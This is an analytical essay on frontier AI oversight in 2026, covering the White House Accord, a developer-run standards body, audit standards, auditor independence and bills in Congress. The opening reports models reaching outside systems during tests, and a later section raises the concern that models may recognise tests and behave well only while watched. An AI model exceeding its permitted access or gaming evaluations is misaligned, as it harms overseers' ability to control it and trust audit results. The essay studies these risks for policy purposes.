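In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

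The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It did not name a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

On 3 December officials met the companies and announced dates for their commitments. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by that date.

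These dates are in an odd order, because a company could meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. A board committee that met at the end of January might then have only four weeks of outside work to read, which is about enough for a short AAL-1 audit of one system. The deadlines do at least let outsiders see whether each company has appointed an auditor, and who it is.

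OpenAI has made separate agreements with four outside evaluators, but the terms of such agreements matter more than the number of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluations took place under confidential contracts written for each evaluation, and that developers could influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators published. An evaluator who has two days with a finished model and needs permission to publish can do little to restrain the developer. Evaluators have much more influence when they see the model during training, choose the tests and can publish bad results.

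### A standards body run by developers

The largest developers also want to write common standards themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

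*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. The planners had not agreed whether it should test models itself, since a government centre already does some of that work.

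The developers' plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The developers' plan has no government overseer so far, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain unsettled. Without oversight or enforcement powers, a company that disliked a strict rule could leave. Responsible Care had a similar weakness, since a careless chemical company could stay in it without improving.

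A shared standard would still solve part of the problem created by each developer having its own framework. If three rivals had to use the same threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, an auditor could compare them, and none could gain by writing a vaguer promise. Rivals also have some reason to keep each other honest, but they share an interest in rules that all three can meet. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the body could make it harder for competitors to enter the market, especially those that release their models' weights. Meta and many other developers of open-weight models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments.

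### What would auditors measure against?

The lack of agreed criteria is a serious objection to all these schemes. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules shared by thousands of companies, whereas AI standards rarely set pass marks. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. California's laws create a register of auditors before anyone has settled those standards, though SB 813 sets up working groups to identify them.

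Auditors can argue that many useful claims can be checked without an agreed threshold, such as whether a developer tested the released version or kept the model weights only on the servers it described. An auditor with access to records can find mistakes about such facts, which can be as dangerous as a badly chosen limit. Auditors who work for several developers would also learn which practices are normal, and could say when one company's threshold is much looser than the others'.

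An audit can check whether a developer's claim is true, but "passed an audit" suggests more than that to most people. Brundage and colleagues describe the same misunderstanding in accounting, where the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise less. They want every report to state its assurance level, assumptions and scope. Reports could also print the developer's threshold next to the verdict, so that readers could see how lenient it was.

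### Who chooses and pays?

Under the White House Accord, each developer hires its own auditor. The experiment in Gujarat gives strong reason to worry about this, because factories' pollution reports there became far more accurate after researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid. AI may be a harder case because there are only a few frontier developers. An auditor with four possible clients may lose a quarter of its income if a harsh report drives one away. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so even one that takes no fee has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

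AB 1405 forbids some conflicts of interest, but Mondaq's account of the law includes no requirement that someone other than the client choose or pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing jobs and jobs at developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, funding would have to come from outside the audited company.

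Developers could adopt that last rule sooner by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would not require a breakthrough in testing, but developers would have to give up control over who sees their most valuable secrets. Some would probably insist on a right to reject an auditor who also works for a rival.

### Can the methods keep up?

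Like certificates, audits go out of date when a developer changes its model or the tools around it. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments up to December 2025 were one-off and focused much more on models than on how companies make decisions. Most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users.

The paper proposes checking different things on different schedules. A company's safety culture or chain of command might need a thorough review once or twice a year. A new model or a serious accident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the deployed system for changes. Each conclusion would expire automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true.

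Expiry dates make clear how long an audit's findings can be relied on, but they do not improve the tests. If a new model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, running the same kind of test more often will keep giving false reassurance. The methods for AAL-2 include a search for this behaviour, but nobody yet knows how often the search would succeed. Until that is known, a clean report on a very capable model deserves less trust than the same report on a weaker one.

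### Interests on the auditors' side

Many of the people who argue for audits could gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which sell or arrange assessments. Another co-author works for Fathom, which was the source of SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the bill. The Transparency Coalition, which praises the state laws, commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones. Law firms that advise companies to prepare for audits may also hope to sell them that advice.

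Developers have ties to people in this debate too. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, and people who have tested frontier models know things that other writers do not. But the ties are a reason to give more weight to claims that can be checked, such as what access an evaluator had, than to predictions about how much good an auditing industry would do.

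Congress is now considering whether private firms should check developers' safety claims at all. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet safety standards that the government sets.

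Government evaluators would not depend on developers for future contracts, and they could apply a government standard instead of the company's own text. But governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.
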